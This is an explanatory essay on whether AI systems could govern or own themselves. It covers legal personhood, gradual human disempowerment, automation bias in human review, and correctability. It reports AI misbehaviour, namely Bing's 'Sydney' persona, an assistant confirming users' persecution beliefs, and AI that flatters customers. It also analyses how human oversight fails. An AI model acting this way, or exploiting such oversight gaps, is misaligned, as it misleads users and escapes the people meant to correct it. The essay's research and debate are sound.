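# Could AI systems govern and own themselves?

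## What do self-government and self-ownership mean for an AI system?

A self-governing AI system sets its own tasks, rules and use of resources in practice, whoever is legally in charge of it. A self-owning AI system holds, in law or in practice, the rights over itself that an owner would otherwise hold. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them. A program could make most of a company's decisions while the shareholders keep all the shares, and a legislature could let a program hold money while people decide how to spend it.

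### Signing and deciding

In 2014 the Polish government introduced a scoring system in its job centres, which operate in almost 350 towns and cities. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, describes how it worked. Staff recorded 24 pieces of information about each unemployed person. Eight, including age and disability, came from registration. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk matched each answer to a fixed list, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. The resulting score put the person into one of three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. About two thirds of people went into the group that received the most resources. Around 30 per cent went into a group for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, to whom job centres in practice offered little.

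Officially, the clerk made the decision, and the score began as advice that the clerk could accept or refuse. Early statistics indicated that clerks refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

Effective control is the power to settle an outcome, and the test for it is whether the outcome would change if the holder wanted it to. Nominal control is formal authority over a decision without that power. The figure of 1 in 100 alone does not show which kind the Polish clerks had, since clerks who agreed with the score 99 times out of 100 would have produced the same number. Their reasons for not refusing are better evidence. A clerk who thinks a result is wrong, has no time to build a case against it and expects trouble for trying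 will probably sign anyway. In many areas the computer was the ultimate decision-maker, according to AlgorithmWatch, while elsewhere staff treated the score as one part of a broader assessment.

Not all the control that the clerks lost passed to a machine. The system applied scoring rules that the government had adopted and could withdraw, and the government decided to abolish the system after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018. So whoever or whatever controls a single case may not control the whole arrangement. Scholars use the word algocracy for government in which algorithms structure or make public decisions, and a fairly simple scoring rule meets that definition.

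Economists had already described the same pattern among human beings. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a superior and a subordinate have to pick a project. The superior learns which projects are good with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise the odds only by spending effort. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. An uninformed superior does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind pick could turn out very badly. The proposal is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well the subordinate's favourite suits her. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

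*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

and the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose that an overloaded superior informs herself in one case out of ten, her subordinate does so in nine out of ten, and α is 0.8. The subordinate then settles 81 per cent of the cases, although the superior could lawfully reverse every one. The superior still receives about 75 per cent of *B*. She would receive 86 per cent if she studied half the cases, but she may well judge that the gain is not worth five times the attention. On this account, a superior can rubber-stamp decisions without being lazy or acting in bad faith.

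Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and the Polish job centres were overloaded. The clerks' fear of their supervisors is a separate cause, which the model leaves out. The model also concerns people with private interests, which a scoring rule does not have, but its mechanism depends on who holds the information, so it applies fairly well to software. A person who reviews an AI system is in one respect worse off than the superior in the model, who knows α, the degree to which her subordinate's interests match her own. The reviewer may not know how well the system's recommendations suit the purpose she serves, and then she cannot tell when approving them has stopped being sensible.

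European data protection law makes a similar distinction. It has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing, and an organisation cannot avoid them by inventing a human role. Official guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The consultation paper adds that no full definition of "meaningful" exists yet.

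### Ownership without control

Large companies separated ownership from management long before computers existed. In "The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control", a chapter of *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, Berle and Means (1932) identified three functions a person can have in an enterprise: holding interests in it, having power over it, and acting with respect to it. A worker who owned his own shop had all three. During the nineteenth century, owners kept the interests and the power but hired managers to act. In the modern corporation, shareholders lost the power too and kept little beyond a claim on the profits.

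Gardiner Means had measured the change a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). He sorted the 200 largest American non-financial companies by who could actually choose the board of directors. Managers with no important shareholding controlled 44 per cent of the companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth. In only 11 per cent of the companies did a person or small group own half or more of the stock. Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two thirds of the companies, and he warned that many of his classifications were careful guesses. Later historians have disputed parts of this picture. Cheffins and Bank (2009) reviewed that work in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* and concluded that the pattern in American public companies was far from uniform, but that the separation of ownership and control remains an appropriate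 reference point.

Managers can gain control of a company without any change in anybody's legal rights. At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34 per cent of its stock, and no director held even 0.1 per cent. A shareholder of that size could attend the annual meeting and cast a vote that hardly counted, stay at home, or sign the vote over to a committee that management had chosen. The committee then elected the directors, so management in effect picked its own successors. Gradual disempowerment, the hypothesized loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, would follow a similar course, with software in the managers' place.

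Berle and Means also explained why owners should care. If a controlling group owns 60 per cent of a company and sells it a property at a $1 million profit, the group's shares lose $600,000, but it still comes out $400,000 ahead, and the other shareholders bear the rest of the loss. The smaller the group's stake, the more it gains from such a deal. The law tries to prevent this by requiring managers to give the business a decent amount of attention, stay faithful to the company's interests and act with reasonable prudence. Berle and Means called the law on this point "the only enforceable safeguard which a security owner really has". The safeguard depends on being able to take the manager to court, and under current law nobody can sue a computer program.

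### Persons, members and managers

A legal person is any being or body that the law allows to hold rights and duties. Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) describes two established kinds, natural persons (human beings who have been born) and artificial persons (such as companies and states). A company holds property in its own name. In Means's example, people would say that Henry Ford owned many factories, but legally the factories belonged to a corporation whose shares he and his family owned.

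Many proposals for AI-run businesses use the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners are called members, and those who run it are called managers. A member may also be a manager. Delaware's 2026 draft bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" separates the roles, so that one member owns the company and an AI agent manages it. Limited liability means that owners normally lose only what they put in, whatever the company owes. If Mary sets up Mary Inc. and it fails, its creditors cannot normally take her house. But if Mary goes bankrupt, her own creditors can reach the company's assets.

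Whether an AI system could be a legal person depends partly on how "legal person" is defined. On the orthodox view, a legal person is anything that holds or can hold rights or duties. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, tests that view with an imaginary law against cruelty to household robots that seem to feel pain. Such a law could give the robots a right if they matter morally for their own sake, but people could still buy and sell them. Animals already have similar protections, but lawyers do not class them as persons.

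Kurki's alternative, the bundle theory, treats legal personhood as a set of separate elements that can be combined in different ways. They include owning property, making contracts, answering for wrongs, having basic protections against harm, and not being anyone's property. Folková (2024), in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, sorts the elements into passive and active ones. An infant is a passive legal person, with rights that others must administer and no responsibility for its acts, while an adult of sound mind is an active one. The combinations can also be unjust, as in the slave states of the American South, where courts could convict a slave of a crime even though the slave was another person's property.

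The theory is contested, but it suits AI systems well, because a legislature could grant some elements of personhood and withhold others instead of deciding the whole question with a single yes or no. It could let an AI system sign contracts without letting it own anything, or make it liable for damage without protecting it from deletion.

### Four combinations of title and control

Setting legal title against effective control gives four cases.

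| Who holds title | Who decides | Example | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | The Ford Motor Company around 1930, with Henry Ford in charge of his family's firm | Yes, in countless firms |
| People | AI | A bank whose software chooses and makes its trades | Yes, for particular kinds of decision |
| AI | AI | A company with no human members that follows an AI system's decisions | No established case; legal scholars dispute whether it is possible |
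| AI | People | Human trustees who manage property for an AI system | No; the nearest human parallel is a child with a guardian |

The bank example shows how people can be the owners while AI makes the decisions. Trading software works faster than any person can follow, so most trades go through without human intervention. Kurki points out that this does not make the software a legal person, because every trade is in the bank's name and binds the bank. Like the Polish government, the bank keeps a different kind of control. Although it cannot step into each trade, it can switch the system off.

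A bank could go further and put the software in charge of a subsidiary company with its own funds. Kurki compares this to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a master let a slave trade with. The slave could make contracts and build up the business. The master was liable only up to the fund's value and could take everything back at will. Kurki thinks the AI-run subsidiary would likewise be an extension of its owner. "Autonomy" could refer either to how separate the assets and debts under the AI's control are from the owner's, or to whether anyone can supervise or cancel what the AI does, and Kurki distinguishes the two. Even if the subsidiary's finances were largely separate and its actions were hard to supervise or cancel, it could still belong entirely to the bank.

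The software in this position increasingly consists of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many actions of their own, such as making payments, entering contracts or writing code. An agent can make many decisions in a row between one human check and the next. The Polish scoring system was not an agent, since it produced one result per person and stopped.

For an AI system to both own assets and make the decisions, the human owner would have to withdraw. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a way to do this under American law: the founder of an LLC binds it by agreement to follow an AI system's decisions and then withdraws, leaving the company without members. Kurki does not vouch for the legal reasoning, but he accepts that if it worked, the AI system would become a legal person, because no one could revoke the arrangement. The company would still hold title to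 the assets, as the company did to the factories in Ford's case.

A different problem arises if an AI system is the owner but people make decisions on its behalf. Means used the example of a child who owns a business and has the interests in it, while a guardian has the power to run it. This arrangement makes sense because the child's welfare matters for its own sake. Kurki holds that an AI system could be a purely passive legal person of this type only if its welfare also mattered for its own sake. The case for this kind of ownership therefore rests on a moral claim that philosophers dispute.

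Some arrangements fit the grid badly. Kurki imagines a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript, with a single AI system doing all its work. Nobody owns the foundation, its human founders fixed its purpose, and its rules might require replacing the system with a newer one every five years. The system would run the foundation, but it would hold rights only as administrator and would lose them when it was replaced.

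### The starting point in law

Current law treats an AI system as property or as a service that someone provides, not as an owner. The property is largely the system's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone with access can copy like any other file. A developer may keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to them, in which case the customer has a contract for a service but doesn't own the model. When an AI system drafts an agreement or places an order, the law usually treats it as a tool. Kurki compares it to a word processor that leaves an important clause out of a contract. The contract most likely stands, and the owner's remedy, if any, is to sue the programmer.

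Kurki wrote in 2023 that legal personhood for AI was still mostly theoretical, but that the pace of development might quickly make it real. A change in the law would also have to specify what the new owner is. Theories of self-ownership start from a human being with one body, whereas a set of weights can run in many copies at once.

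## How could control pass to AI systems while people keep their titles?

Managers gained control of the Pennsylvania Railroad without any change in the shareholders' legal rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control to AI systems in a similarly undramatic way. People would hand over one task after another because a machine did it better or more cheaply, and no system would need to rebel or seek power. Voters, ministers and shareholders would keep their formal positions, but their wishes would affect outcomes less and less.

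### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the observation that governments, markets and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want. They do so partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot work without people. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive. Firms need workers and have to pay them, and what the workers buy then guides what firms produce. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think that this need for people may matter more than votes, although it is harder to notice because no society has ever been without it.

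Governments also need people to enforce their rules and to obey them. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. A government that mistreats the population they come from risks being overthrown. Most states collect taxes and keep order largely because citizens comply without coercion.

Cheap AI substitutes would remove the need for people's work and cooperation. If AI systems did most of the work, households would lose most of their wages and have less to spend, so their choices would have less influence on what is produced. Tax revenue would come mainly from the profits of AI companies, so a government would lose little by neglecting schools. Automated police would not refuse orders and could detect protests before they grew. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored the voters would face weaker consequences.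 Ministers might still sign every law while relying on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and interpret existing ones.

Culture would lose a similar safeguard. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, and a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without being good for anyone. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' systems behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the behaviour spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

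The last step of the argument is that damage can spread between the economy, the state and the public through the same connections that could let the state correct the economy or the public correct the state. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Remedies can also shift the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy food, but they now rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them.

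In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than today but direct very little of the economy's activity. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

### What the argument rests on

Kulveit and colleagues argue and illustrate this case but do not test it or present new data. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, is a position paper. The figures on spending and wages show that the economy depends on people now, but they cannot show how institutions would behave if that dependence ended.

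The closest real comparison is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens. Citizens of such states take less part in politics, and rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. This supports the idea that governments listen to people more when they need them, though the link is not automatic. Norway was already a democracy when it became a major oil producer, and it has remained one. Every rentier state also still needs human soldiers and officials, so none is a full example of a government that doesn't need people.

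The timing is uncertain too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips, for example, could halt the process before people became unnecessary.

### Pressure on a single organisation

The argument that society could hand control to AI systems depends on many separate decisions to delegate. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates one with an imaginary hammer manufacturer, Hammer Co. In the example, robots can make hammers far faster than the company's workers, and AI agents can run the business side. The owner may prefer to keep her managers, but if a competitor sells hammers for less by letting agents choose suppliers and set prices, she may have to do the same or close.

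A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also owe human staff a minimum wage and social security contributions. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the expectation of automation also encourages it, because firms and students stop investing in skills that a machine may soon replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive.

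Competition rewards firms for delegating decisions to software only while the software decides well enough, so a firm that hands control to a poor system will lose money. A law could also require every firm to keep the same human checks, so that no firm in that market would be at a disadvantage for having them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the more such a law costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and that countries without the law may outcompete those with it.

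Speed adds to the pressure to hand decisions to AI. A manager who approves every price change by hand cannot keep up with a rival whose software changes prices every second. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing dependence in which, once AI-run operations set the pace, other organisations need more AI to match it.

Even when no decision is urgent, there can be too many for people to review properly. Suppose an agency has 20 reviewers, each working 480 minutes a day, and its software produces 10,000 decisions a day. If the reviewers never take a break, they have about 58 seconds per decision. If the volume rises tenfold, they have under 6 seconds. To get back to 58 seconds, the agency would have to hire 180 more reviewers, which would cancel some of the savings from automation.

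The agency could instead have its staff study a random sample properly. At ten minutes a case, 20 reviewers can study 960 cases a day, which is nearly a tenth of 10,000 but less than a hundredth of 100,000. If the software makes a particular mistake in 1 per cent of cases, the reviewers will still come across it about ten times a day at either volume, and the agency can then correct the software. So the agency may keep control of the general rule while losing control of individual cases. At the higher volume, 99,040 people a day receive a decision that no human has looked at. AI agents make the workload harder to calculate, since each one makes many linked decisions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue as an open question.

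More reviewing time would not solve the problem of complexity. If software narrows a company's 400 possible suppliers to a shortlist of three, the purchasing manager can choose freely among the three, but she cannot choose a fourth that she has never heard of. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to argue that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

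Reviewers also need the skill to recognise a bad decision, and delegation can wear that skill away. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who does many similar tasks and gives a share *p* of them to an AI system. Her skill is *s* and the AI's skill is *a*, both between 0 and 1. Practice raises her skill, and disuse lowers it with strength Δ. She delegates more whenever the AI's work turns out better than her own. In symbols,

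d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

where κ is the speed at which her habits adjust. The first square bracket sets the gain from practice against the loss from disuse. The second compares her errors with the AI's.

If she always delegates the same share of her tasks, her skill settles at a single level. With Δ = 2, for example, someone who delegates a fifth of her tasks ends up with a skill of about 0.67. If she instead adjusts how much she delegates according to her results, she ends up in one of two stable states. She either returns to full skill and delegates nothing, or loses the skill and delegates everything. If she and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5, she moves towards full delegation when she begins by delegating more than a third of her tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.8, that threshold falls to 11 per cent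 or lower. A better AI system therefore makes her more likely to lose the skill, and her results may look better for some time than they would have without AI before they become worse.

Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to data, and the long-run loss depends on the assumption that practice alone would eventually make a person perfect. If an AI system outperforms the best human experts, delegating all the work to it would not lower the quality, but would leave nobody able to check it. Huang and Vishnoi cite studies of writing, programming and mathematics in which people did better with AI help and worse once it was removed. The model suggests that employers have staff do a fixed share of the work themselves, however good the software looks.

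### Why control is hard to take back

Suppose the agency with 100,000 decisions a day wants people to make the decisions again. At ten minutes a case, it would need about 2,080 trained staff, but it has 20. The people who used to do the work have left or forgotten how, and new recruits would have few colleagues to learn from. Other organisations have also come to rely on fast answers. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares deeply embedded AI to a power grid, which a country cannot shut off without immense harm.

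A country that removed AI from its armed forces while its enemies kept theirs could be outmatched, so its government might feel unable to give up the systems even if it distrusted them. Officials would probably also ask AI systems to estimate what the country would lose by removing AI and to draft the alternatives. The advice could be honest and still leave out options that the officials would have preferred. Kulveit and colleagues expect that checking the advice might require more AI.

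Some governments have overcome smaller obstacles than these. Poland abolished its scoring system for unemployed people after a court ruling, but its job centres still had their clerks, and no rival country gained an advantage when the scoring stopped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI does not have to lead to this, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still prevent the outcome, but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for doing so.

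### Loss of control by everyone or by most people

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that gradual disempowerment adds little to two risks researchers already study. One is misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers or users did not intend. The other is the concentration of power among a few people. The post argues that every convincing version of the story involves one or the other.

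The critic argues that if AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems do earn wages, cheap copying may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax what remains. Competition doesn't force anyone to let AI systems own assets either, because an owner can compete just as well by having her software work unsupervised to make her as much money as possible. The owners of capital would therefore keep their influence, though most people own little capital and could still lose theirs.

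It is even harder to explain how political leaders would lose power this way. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. Truthful AI systems would warn them that they were about to lose power, and such a small group could probably agree to prevent it. The critic guesses, without a supporting calculation, that all of humanity losing control despite alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

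Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that much depends on what "aligned" means. In his view, gradual disempowerment could still happen even if an AI system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between people's wishes tolerably well. It would not happen if "aligned" meant that AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but that is a far more demanding standard. He also thinks shares offer less protection than they seem to, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them.

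Kulveit's main answer concerns the leaders. A government's AI systems could serve the state as an institution, and its leaders might end up approving whatever the systems propose. Or the systems could obey one person, such as a president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. His example of a title without power is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money, but the present king has hardly any say in either. The critic asked why leaders would not notice the change and adjust the systems' goals, and why systems loyal to the state would not pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people.

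Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, and the French king's execution gave the remaining monarchs a reason to cooperate. The history shows that a title can long outlast the power that came with it, but it is weaker evidence that power can slip away unnoticed, which is what Kulveit and colleagues need it to show.

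The critic also tried to build the strongest case for the other side. In that scenario, about 20 AI companies and several rival blocs compete. Their AI systems do not seek power but divert a growing share of resources to worthless ends. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells them what is happening. Governments cannot make binding agreements because none will let the others inspect how it trained its systems. The critic found this case more convincing than expected, but still less worrying than AI that seeks power or a coup by people using AI.

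Both sides accept that most people could lose their influence, and the evidence from rentier states bears on that point. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives another reason to expect this, arguing that AI that faithfully obeys a few people would give them more power than any group has ever had. The claim that those few would also lose control is more speculative, because it assumes well-informed leaders would fail to protect themselves. Whether they keep control may make little difference to ordinary voters, who would still have a vote in either case, but one with no effect.

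The critic also argues that, whoever ends up in charge, gradual problems leave time to respond and will be better understood once they appear. Waiting is reasonable while problems remain reversible, but it is risky if skilled staff disappear in the meantime. The critic's other argument is that handing decisions to AI could be good if AI decides better than selfish or badly informed people. Some research supports this possibility. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews models in which groups must pool contributions to avert a shared loss. In one of them, choosing a ready-made agent to act for you brings the greatest benefit in the long run. But these results concern how well people fare, and people can fare well under arrangements they have no power to change.

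### AI that stays correctable

Some researchers would build AI systems so that people can always correct them or switch them off, a property called corrigibility. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making corrigibility a system's only goal, to prevent a catastrophic loss of human agency. The system's actions should be easy to understand and reverse, and it should shut down without resisting when asked. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead proposes a system whose goal is to preserve people's power to bring about whatever they might want. Its analysis of simplified situations suggests that such a system would follow orders and accept correction.

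Corrigible software would not resist people's attempts to take back control, but corrigibility would not give the 20 reviewers more than six seconds per decision or bring back the staff who have left. A firm that was free to correct its system might also choose not to, because it would lose customers. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system separately is not enough, and that society could move in a direction few people want even if every system does what its user asks. Much also depends on who makes the corrections, because a fully corrigible system could obey a dictator.

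### Models and measurements

Researchers have only begun to make the argument measurable. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member to settle the decision. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle the matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of the ten still consists entirely of people.

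The model covers three ways for people to lose influence. Organisations can remove them from decisions, give AI systems a place among the decision-makers, or let AI systems choose which options the decision-makers see. In the committee example, an AI system that only drew up the shortlist would leave all ten coalitions human, so counting seats would not reveal its influence. The process ends when one minimal coalition decides everything. By this definition, that coalition could be a small group of people instead of AI systems, which is the outcome the forum critic expects. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making and keep the expertise to do so.

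A model of this kind can show what to measure, but it cannot show that people are losing control. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) has a similar limit. Its economic model has people's share of labour income shrinking as AI does more of the work, but it assumes from the start that wages fall. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone.

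The largest body of direct evidence concerns individual users. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined real conversations with its assistant (1.5 million, according to the newsletter essay *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*). They looked for cases in which the assistant could distort people's picture of reality or lead them to judge or act against their own values. They do not treat deferring to the assistant as harmful in itself, and they distinguish these cases from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But they suggest a connection between the two, because people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams work faster but their output fits human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even though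 a person takes part in all of it.

Evidence from workplaces is thinner. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. The argument predicts such a shift, but it would also happen if people gave up routine work and kept the important decisions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests some warning signs, including how often people override an AI recommendation and how much time they have to decide. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, as the Polish figure of 1 in 100 showed. To tell whether people agree with the AI or have given up challenging it, researchers need cases in which they already know the right answer.

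## Does a human reviewer keep control of an automated decision?

Governments and companies often respond to worries about automated decisions by promising human oversight, which means a person must review the system's decisions, approve them or be able to override them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), every regulatory regime relies on this safeguard. The right to override a system only helps if the reviewer notices when it is wrong. Researchers measure how often people notice by planting errors in the system's advice.

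### Experiments with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

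The physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial was small and the patients were fictitious. Both groups had access to the AI, so the result does not show that doctors do worse with ChatGPT than without it.

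Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this bias leads people to act on bad advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface design and whether people are held accountable for the result.

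An earlier experiment with radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and showed them a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. A hospital would probably notice a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. The experiment also involved no real AI product, so it measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

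Reviewers can let discrimination through as well as mistakes. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab's summary (2025). The choice of system therefore affected who got a job or a loan, and the reviewers did not cancel out the difference.

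Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The four that did not find it all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work, and where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. So some of the laboratory results may exaggerate the bias in real offices. But radiologists have shown it when rating mammograms, which is part of their job, so expertise is not a dependable protection.

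Reviewers can also distrust a system too much. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had labelled. Those who liked AI left more of its errors uncorrected, while sceptics changed more correct labels but were still more accurate overall.

### The control problem

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" points out that an organisation usually automates a task because a machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check the machine. If the machine processes more information than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot follow its work closely enough to tell whether it is correct, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

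Researchers now use the term "control problem" for the tendency of people who supervise a reliable but imperfect system to become complacent and rely on it too much. One reason is that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for much more than half an hour. A supervisor also comes to trust a system that has been right for weeks and sees little reason to check it, particularly if she has other work to do. Her own skills may fade while the machine does the task, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation.

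The control problem is worst with fairly good systems, which still make serious mistakes but work well enough that people stop checking them. People stay alert when a system fails often, and a system that almost never fails does little damage even if nobody is watching. Improving the software can therefore make the whole arrangement more dangerous for a while.

One response is to let software handle, unsupervised, only the parts of a decision that it performs better than any person, and have people do the rest themselves. At a border, for example, a machine could check passports while officers question travellers. The officers then have work that holds their attention instead of watching a screen. This only helps if the automated part is extremely reliable, since an unreliable passport reader would need its own supervisor. An organisation can also insert known errors to check whether reviewers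 are still paying attention.

The control problem complicates the test for effective control, which is whether the outcome would change if the holder wanted it to. The radiologists passed this test because they could have entered any rating they liked, but the suggestion had already influenced which rating they wanted to enter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two stricter conditions. The system's behaviour should respond to the human's reasons, and it should be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who wants to hire on merit but approves the choices of a discriminatory system fails the first condition, even though she could have rejected every choice.

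### Deference in ordinary conversations

Laboratory experiments show how people respond to errors planted by researchers, but not how often people hand over their judgement in daily life. The best evidence on that comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, all from consumer accounts between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers did not need to read the conversations because an AI model rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: false beliefs, moral judgements left to the assistant, and personal decisions left to it. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

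Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that government agencies or relatives were persecuting them. The other two risks were each severe in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

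The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who sent a message the assistant had written and later regretted it. They found that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and against their own values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never tell the assistant. In separate data from users who chose to give feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average, so people may not object to losing control in this way, at least at the time.

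The study provides little evidence about officials who review automated decisions. Its users were mostly seeking help with their own lives or work through consumer accounts, whereas an official who approves a benefits decision has legal duties, a workload and a supervisor, and the decision affects somebody else. The researchers could not follow what users did afterwards. They also did not compare users' decisions with known right answers, so a government cannot use the low rates to estimate how many errors its reviewers would miss.

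### When review reduces errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Review can fail that test even when reviewers catch some of the software's mistakes, because they add mistakes of their own. Suppose a system decides 10,000 applications and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, which is 500 errors. Reviewers catch a fifth of these, leaving 400, but they also overturn 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285. The total is then 685 errors, so review has raised the error rate from 5 to 6.85 per cent.

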